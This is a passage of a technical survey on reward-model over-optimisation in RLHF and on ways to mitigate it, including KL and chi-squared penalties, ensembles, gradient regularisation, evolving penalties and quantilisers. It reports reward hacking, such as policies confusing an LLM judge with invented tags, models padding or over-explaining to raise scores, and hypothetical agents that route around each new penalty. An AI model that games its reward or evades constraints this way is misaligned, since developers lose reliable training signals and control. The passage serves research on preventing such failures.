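- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

If scores r follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting by exp(r / b) shifts the whole curve up by σ²/b and produces a KL of σ²/(2b²) nats. The gain is therefore σ × √(2 × KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

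According to the formulas, best-of-n sampling loses its entire gain at four times the KL at which the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

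Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, a larger weight made the policy settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have done. At any given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones but no measurable improvement in gold scores. This fits the theory, since p\* has the highest proxy reward for its KL, and a higher proxy reward helps only where the proxy is right. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

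*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. Correcting for the model's tendency to write long answers didn't remove the decline.

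### How much KL the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve, and the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats, and any KL beyond that risks over-optimisation.

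Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so this test shows that returns diminish very quickly but doesn't establish the exact formula. For two larger proxies trained on noise-free labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and haven't yet tested the rule by training a policy.

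### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can protect the true objective also depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

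If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero. The policy used in the proof raises the probability of an extremely high reward, t, to about c/t. This adds about c to the average reward, and the KL divergence needed to do so shrinks as t grows.

Suppose the reference model produces a reward of about t with probability 1/t², and the aim is to add 10 to the average. A policy can do this by producing a reward of 1,000 in 1% of its answers, which takes a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Producing a reward of a million in one answer in 100,000 adds the same amount but takes only 0.00015 nats. If rewards instead follow a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that the divergence needed increases with t. Producing a reward 1,000 standard deviations above average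 in 1% of answers would take about 5,000 nats.

If the true value is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the KL is close to zero. The policy then gets an enormous proxy reward while its answers are no more useful than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for p\* also no longer defines a probability distribution, because Z is infinite at every weight.

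The opposite result needs more assumptions. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as b shrinks to zero. For example, if the error and the true value follow independent bell curves, tilting towards a high total raises both. This theorem is a counterexample to the claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that harm is inevitable at high KL budgets when the proxy is imperfect.

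The weakest assumption is that the reward model's error is independent of an answer's true quality. In the earlier example, the rewards are only 0 and 10, so there is no heavy tail, but the error falls on a bad answer, and lowering b only makes that answer more common. Gao and colleagues reasoned similarly that if the only problem were independent, bell-curve noise, the gold score would never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption.

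They also measured the tails of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used the larger one to score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens.

A search for token sequences that the larger model overrated found nothing dangerous either. Using the best one in 1% of answers would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Two models are a small sample, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues add that the heavy-tailed theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Capping the reward would rule out these policies.

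### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also make the reward estimate more conservative. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They optimised the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In some tests, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate human inconsistency.

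In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious scores showed no over-optimisation. The ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and had no notable effect on performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

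*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives how large the penalty for disagreement should be. If the uncertainty about a score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cautious score is

μ − σ² / (2b)

The correction grows as the KL weight b shrinks. Suppose the ensemble's scores for the flawed answer average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and its members agree on the scores of all other answers. At b = 2, the cautious score is 6 and the flawed answer's probability falls from 13% to 2%. At b = 1, the cautious score is 2 and the probability falls from 96% to 0.7%.

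This works only if the reward models disagree about the flawed answer. If all five make the same mistake, σ and the correction are both zero. In a related approach, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to give low scores to the overrated answers that a policy picks for their high scores, while still fitting the human comparisons.

### Limits on each reward

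In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed limiting the reward itself. Their method first finds by experiment the score at which each reward model stops being a useful guide. It then trains the policy to stay below those scores while keeping the KL low, using multipliers that adjust during training.

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested this method against a gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). The proxy reward stayed near its threshold, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing.

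Like the cost limit in Safe RLHF, a limit on the average score allows occasional extremes, so the gold reward can change while the average proxy reward stays the same. Dai and colleagues also found the method unstable and attribute this to its use of Lagrange multipliers.

### Chi-squared penalties

A different measure of distance can penalise rare answers more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts by defining a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the reference model. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy had.

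They recommend a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which for a single prompt is

χ² = sum over all answers of (p(y) − q(y))² / q(y)

If the correlation is ρ and each reward is in units of its standard deviation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. Moving from the base policy to the new one can raise the average of the uncorrelated part by at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ². Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes the penalty's strength proportional to √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.6 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.31 for a correlation of 0.95.

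Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when a rare answer becomes common. Raising the flawed answer from 0.1% to 13% uses 0.51 nats of KL but gives a χ² of 16.5. The best policy under a χ² penalty raises probabilities in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. Suppose its weight is set so that both penalties agree for very small changes:

| KL weight b | Flawed answer under KL | Flawed answer under matching χ² |
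|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 96% | 1.1% |

The flawed answer still becomes more common. The guarantee doesn't cover this example because the proxy's correlation with the true reward is negative, since the only answer the proxy favours is a bad one.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each policy takes each action in each situation, whereas standard practice compares only the choice of action. The difference matters in long tasks because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different situations. They tested traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and language-model training. Penalising differences in these frequencies gave a higher true reward in every setting, and χ² was usually less sensitive than KL to the choice of weight.

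### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Ideally, a penalty would apply only where the reward model is unreliable. Dai and colleagues estimate where that is from the reward model's training data. They train a model to learn which next tokens (words or pieces of words) are plausible in that data, and they count an answer as supported if every token is plausible. When they compared the policy's answers with the initial model's, the reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time for supported answers and 58.1% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

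The method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. It is more like a hinge penalty than a KL penalty, since the policy can move freely within the supported region. In tests with three sizes of proxy, it achieved the highest gold reward and avoided over-optimisation at distances where KL penalties of various weights failed to prevent it. It can't correct mistakes that the reward model makes about familiar answers.

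Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the reward model's internal representation to detect unfamiliar answers. They train the reward model to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation. Their penalty grows with an answer's distance, in the representation, from the reference model's typical answers, so the policy can change its wording freely as long as it stays close to them by that measure. Developers can also use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training.

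### Gradient regularisation

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective, instead of penalising distance. This steers training towards flatter areas. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change in the answer would lose most of the score.

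The program estimates the effect of this term by computing the gradient, moving the model slightly along it and computing the gradient again. In one test, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers already took 7.4 seconds.

They compared the method with a KL penalty on three kinds of reward. The first was a reward model for general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. The other two scored answers to school mathematics problems, one with a rule that checks the answer and its format, and the other with a small language model as the judge.

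| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | Measure | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | Win rate | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | Win rate | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | Win rate | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | Accuracy | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
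| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | Accuracy | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped with every reward model and judge, but not with the rule. In the most striking case, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, because policies trained this way learned to confuse the judge, for example with extra brackets and invented tags.

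Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the KL penalty but regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r / b) again, so two rounds at b = 2 give the same best policy as one round at b = 1, and in the example 96% of that policy's answers are flawed. But in a summarisation test, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty weight did as well. The researchers attribute the gain to the flatter areas that training reaches before each reset. The resets made almost no difference with the largest model from another family.

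All these models are small by 2026 standards. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour a broad, flat region where the proxy is wrong.

### Distributionally robust training

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) suppose that the true rewards could differ from the proxy by up to some total amount. Standard robust training maximises the reward in the worst such case. Their method minimises the largest regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward possible in the same case.

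The ideal policy spreads its probability over answers with nearly equal scores. If two answers score 10 and 9 and the total error can be at most 4, the policy gives the first 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. If the error can be at most 1, it always gives the first. Spreading probability this way reduces the risk of choosing wrongly between answers with close scores, but it doesn't protect against one badly overrated answer. If the allowed error is below 10, the ideal policy would always give the flawed answer from the earlier example. The practical version raises the allowed error as the policy moves away from its starting point, but has no KL penalty.

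Wang and colleagues trained a policy of 0.5 billion parameters with several methods and recorded the highest gold reward that each reached, as a gain over the initial model:

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO (standard) | 1.27 |
| PPO (standard) | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Penalty for unsupported tokens | 0.96 |
| Information-based reward model | 0.87 |
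| Standard robust training | 0.79 |

GRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, ran here without a KL penalty, so the table doesn't show whether robust regret beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

The low scores for ensembles and for the penalty on unsupported tokens seem to contradict the earlier studies because the studies measured different things. Coste and colleagues compared final scores, which are higher when a method prevents a decline. Peak scores don't reflect that benefit, and in practice nobody has a gold model to identify the peak.

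### Reasoning models without a KL penalty

Developers now often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a rule can supply the reward. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work of this kind has generally dropped the KL penalty so that the model can move further from its starting point. They cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability.

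Their own results support dropping the KL penalty when a rule computes the reward, since the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points and made little difference to the larger one's. But even when the rule is correct, training without the penalty can improve accuracy on easy problems while reducing it on hard ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, training without the penalty improved accuracy at every level of difficulty for the first 250 steps. Over the next 750 steps, accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, both rose, to 89.2% and 16.2%.

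## Penalising bad strategies one by one

A KL penalty discourages any change from the reference model, good or bad. Developers can instead penalise the specific behaviours they object to, and add penalties as new problems appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the website Arbital that a capable optimiser would keep finding ways around such penalties.

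### Edge instantiation

People who state a goal usually have typical examples in mind, but the highest-scoring example tends to be extreme. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with Bill Hibbard's early proposal to train AI systems to make people smile, using pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would produce an enormous number of microscopic smiley faces. Smaller faces take less material, so, as in the boundary argument, the count is highest when each face is as small as the definition allows.

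In another example, someone asks an agent to fill a cauldron. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop. Forbidding it to move more than 50 kilograms doesn't help, because it can build other agents to carry the rest.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

After a penalty rules out the best-scoring strategy, the next best may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. The cauldron example also shows this pattern, which Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes.

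The article describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to make people happy. It tells jokes and helps with chores until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, and when they penalise every known drug, it plans to invent a new one. They then penalise giving people drugs by force, and it considers paying humans to do so, then advertising heroin. After one more penalty, it goes back to chores. Once nobody can modify it, it discovers that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

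The argument has three preconditions:

- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, so if one route is blocked, it may find a similar route that works as well.
- The domain is too complicated for anyone to be sure of describing every similar strategy. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a ban on the centre square has no loopholes, because anyone can check the other eight.
- Nobody can specify exactly what counts as a good outcome. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need an endless list of exceptions.

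The follow-up post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that a banned behaviour probably scored highly, since the system was attempting it. Close variants of that behaviour are therefore likely to score highly too.

Yudkowsky's only real-world evidence is an analogy with people, who often respond to a new law by doing something similar that is barely legal. He concedes that people obeying laws are a poor model of an algorithm.

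### The forbidden interval

Suppose a strategy is a single number, x, and the proxy objective is −(x − 5)², which is highest at x = 5. All strategies between 3 and 7 are harmful. The developers have seen harm only near 5, so they add a flat penalty for any x strictly between 4 and 6.

The best unpenalised strategies are 4 and 6, which score −1. If the penalty is 0.5, a strategy of 5 scores −0.5, so the optimiser stays at 5. If the penalty is more than 1, the optimiser moves to 4 or 6, which incur no penalty but are still harmful.

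| Penalised range | Penalty | Score at 5 | Best score outside the range | Optimiser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 5 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 4 or 6 |
| 3 to 7 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 5 |
| 3 to 7 | 5 | −5 | −4 | 3 or 7 |

The third row shows what can happen if the developers notice the harm at 4 and widen the range without raising the penalty. The penalty is now smaller than the loss from leaving the range, so the optimiser returns to 5. A flat penalty works only if it exceeds the square of half the range's width. Even then, the optimiser stops at the edge of the harmful region, so a small error in locating that edge would matter.

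Plain gradient ascent would not respond to any of these penalties, because a flat penalty has no slope inside the range. The method would climb to 5 however large the penalty was. Reinforcement learning does respond to flat penalties, because it compares the scores of sampled answers.

The number of penalties needed depends on how many numbers describe a strategy. Suppose each new penalty is very large and covers everything within 0.5 of the last strategy the optimiser chose. When one number describes a strategy, clearing the range from 3 to 7 takes seven penalties. When ten numbers describe a strategy and the harmful region is a ball of radius 2, clearing it takes at least 4¹⁰ penalties, or about a million, because the ball has 4¹⁰ times the volume that each penalty covers.

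Instead of penalising strategies one by one, developers can penalise a whole category, if they can define it. Arbital argues that this is harder than it sounds, because even a category with a one-word name, such as "poisonous" molecules, can have a very complicated shape. The argument is weaker now that a language model can apply a category from a short description, without a formal definition. But a language model used as a judge is another proxy, and some policies in the gradient-regularisation experiments learned to confuse their judge.

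### Is the design hopeless anyway?

A commenter on the article, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, largely agreed with the argument but thought it counted against one design rather than against the prospects for aligning AI in general. He wrote that a system designed to maximise something except for a list of bad solutions "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so people were unlikely to build one. In his view, if nobody can define the true objective explicitly, developers need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit objective.

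Yudkowsky answered that the real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems would search for the maximum of something over a complicated domain. He expected that they would, and thought Christiano would disagree and point to approval agents, which choose the actions a person would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximise once someone worked out the design in detail.

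The commenter is right that the argument applies only to systems that maximise an incomplete objective. But people do build such systems, contrary to the prediction that they wouldn't. Training on a reward model is a search for high scores on an imperfect proxy, and developers do add penalties for specific faults.

### Penalties added during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the process. They trained a language model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps to write either counselling replies or short stories. The training reward was

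reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of listed faults in the answer)

Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent answers and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. Each time, it could add one penalty to a list. A third model checked every answer against the list, and the program dropped a penalty once no sampled answer triggered it.

They measured quality with separate benchmarks, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories.

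| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The penalties prevented most of the decline and raised the best score. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges confirmed the counselling result.

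So penalising faults one at a time worked better than not penalising them. The record of new penalties still looks much like Yudkowsky's story. In the counselling run, five of the 20 penalties were for explaining too much:

| Step | Penalised behaviour |
|---|---|
| 25 | Adding scientific explanation when assigning a simple activity |
| 57 | Explaining the clinical mechanism when suggesting an exercise |
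| 102 | Giving an unrequested lecture on why a symptom matters |
| 162 | Explaining at length why a technique works |
| 177 | Explaining at length how a technique works before proposing it |

In the story run, penalties for excessive length appeared at steps 25 and 30. One returned at step 45 with a new description that mentioned repeated epilogues. At step 50, a separate penalty targeted overlong sentimental endings.

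These lists may show that the model switched to close variants that escaped the existing penalties, or that it never stopped over-explaining and the second model kept finding new names for the same habit. An automatic check rejected proposals that overlapped with a current penalty, but the descriptions at steps 162 and 177 are hard to tell apart. Knowing whether one variant became more common as another declined would settle the question, but the study doesn't report this.

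The penalties seem to have reduced the total number of listed faults, not just replaced some with others. After training on the reward model alone, over 90% of counselling replies had at least one of the 20 faults, and the average was more than four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two. The count excludes any faults that weren't on the list.

The most common faults never disappeared completely. As in the forbidden interval, a penalty of 0.5 isn't enough if a fault raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5. Penalties also came late, because the second model could only list habits that had already appeared. Until a penalty explicitly covered replies beginning with "Okay", their share grew as quickly as it did with the reward model alone, where it reached about 60%.

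Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of answers to the roughly 30,000 original examples. The new pairs favoured replies without the listed faults. A policy trained on the new reward model still improved on the benchmark at first and then got worse.

They describe the 15 faults found in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, but at least six closely resemble faults on the first list, including stacked questions, over-explaining and repeating what the patient has just said. Curt replies, such as "Night", were a clearer change, because the original faults had mostly made replies longer.

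### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A penalty can also change a feature other than the one it targets. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score minus a length penalty. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
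|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

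Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the optimiser from length to confidence. This is plausible, because cutting doubts and qualifications shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident. But the model may have become less accurate because it had less room to work out its answers. In either case, confidence isn't a close variant of length, so the result supports the claim that penalising one feature can make another worse, which is looser than Yudkowsky's claim.

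It is hard to predict which feature will change. The training runs showed no significant change in sycophancy, although a separate study gave reason to think a length penalty might increase it. In that study of 14,375 responses from eight models, answers that sided with a person who was in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt.

The length penalty was a fixed weighted sum, so it rewarded further cuts even to short answers. Corrections to the reward model can also overshoot. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a standard set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models they tested favoured shorter ones after the correction.

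They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed collection of answers can reliably show whether a correction has worked. In a simplified version of their example, the proxy adds up length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. All three follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in the reference model's answers. With a KL penalty of weight b, removing length from the proxy changes the average quality after training by

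−(correlation between length and quality) / b

The correction lowers quality if longer answers from the reference model tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. Testing on the fixed collection gives the same result in both cases, because the collection doesn't depend on the reference model. Developers therefore have to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure several features of the results. In a survey of 30 published corrections, none was reported with enough of these measurements to show that it had removed a bias without making something else worse.

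### A repetition penalty that worked

Sometimes a single penalty is enough. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the reward depended partly on the length of a model's reasoning. With enough training, the model padded its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Adding a penalty for repeated sequences of words when training an 8-billion-parameter model made its reasoning shorter and improved its results. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole answer.

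This may have worked because a program can easily detect exact repetition. The model could still have padded its reasoning by paraphrasing itself, but if it did, the padding wasn't enough to cancel the improvement.

These experiments show that penalising specific behaviours can help but often leaves related problems in place. None of them clearly shows a model switching from a penalised behaviour to its nearest variant, so the claim that models do this still rests mainly on theory and analogy.

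### Satisficing

Arbital lists several ways to avoid extreme solutions. The objective could cover everything people value, or the system could avoid large effects of any kind, though the article reports no known formula for this. Designers could also limit how hard the system optimises, for example by satisficing, which means accepting any solution that is good enough.

One version gives a score of 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected score still has a reason to go to extremes, because building extra agents to keep refilling the cauldron might raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

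Another version accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. This removes the reason to seek a higher score, but a plan that floods the workshop still passes. An earlier stage of the system might select that plan for some other reason, such as using less disk space. The system might also meet its target by building another agent that maximises the score.

In the forbidden-interval example, a satisficer that accepts any proxy score of at least −9 can choose any x from 2 to 8. If it chooses at random, the result is harmful two-thirds of the time. If it keeps the first acceptable strategy it finds, the outcome depends on where the search starts.

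### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, introduced in a 2016 paper, chooses at random from the best strategies in a base distribution, such as the things a person might plausibly do. A q-quantiliser chooses from the top fraction q, ranked by expected score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantiliser, which chooses from the top 10%.

Choosing from the top fraction q makes each strategy at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm can't be negative, this gives

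expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / q

For a 0.1-quantiliser, expected harm is at most ten times the base level, even if nobody knows which strategies are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method does better on the objective while meeting this kind of limit on harm.

A quantiliser restricts rare, overrated answers more tightly than a KL penalty does. For example, the reference model gives the flawed answer one time in 1,000, and the reward model scores it at 10. A 0.1-quantiliser gives that answer at most 1% of the time and has a KL of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The best policy under a KL penalty gives it 44% of the time at almost the same KL. Both methods also restrict good answers that are rare.

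The bound is useful only if harm is rare in the base distribution. If the base distribution in the forbidden-interval example is uniform from 0 to 10, 40% of strategies are harmful. The top 10% by proxy score, those from 4.5 to 5.5, are all harmful.

The increases in probability also multiply over repeated decisions. If a harmful plan takes five choices, a 0.1-quantiliser that makes them one by one can make the plan up to 100,000 times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once limits the factor to ten, but requires a base distribution over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

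MIRI also suggests that a quantiliser is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser. If people rarely build maximisers, doing so has a low probability in the base distribution, and quantilising can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1/q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended the theory to cases where human demonstrations supply the base distribution. If the proxy never underrates a strategy and overrates the demonstrations by at most k on average, then

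average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − k/q

With no other information, quantilising gives the best possible guarantee in this case. If the proxy can underrate strategies without limit as well as overrate them, quantilising gives no guarantee, and copying the demonstrations is the safest choice.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. Standard reinforcement learning exploited all three:

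- A car that had to reach a finish line earned proxy reward for being further to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill.
- A hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, so it fell over.
- A pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points indefinitely, which the designer didn't want.

Quantilisers achieved higher true rewards than reinforcement learning on every task, but only one, a 0.01-quantiliser controlling the hopping robot, clearly beat imitation of the demonstrations. In the car and pinball tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilisers would work best. The programs had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that learning.

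### Permitted lists

Arbital recommends listing the kinds of strategy that a system may use, instead of penalising those it may not, so that a strategy nobody thought of is excluded by default rather than allowed.

In the forbidden-interval example, suppose developers allow only strategies from 8 to 9. The optimiser chooses 8, which is harmless but still on the boundary of what the developers allow, so mistakes in what they allow matter. If they allow strategies from 6 to 9, the optimiser chooses 6, which is harmful.

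A permitted list also excludes good strategies that nobody thought to include, which reduces the benefit of using an optimiser. Dai and colleagues tested a penalty on unsupported answers, which is a rough, automatic version of such a list. The penalty has the same weakness as the list from 6 to 9, because it does not penalise familiar answers even when the reward model overrates them.
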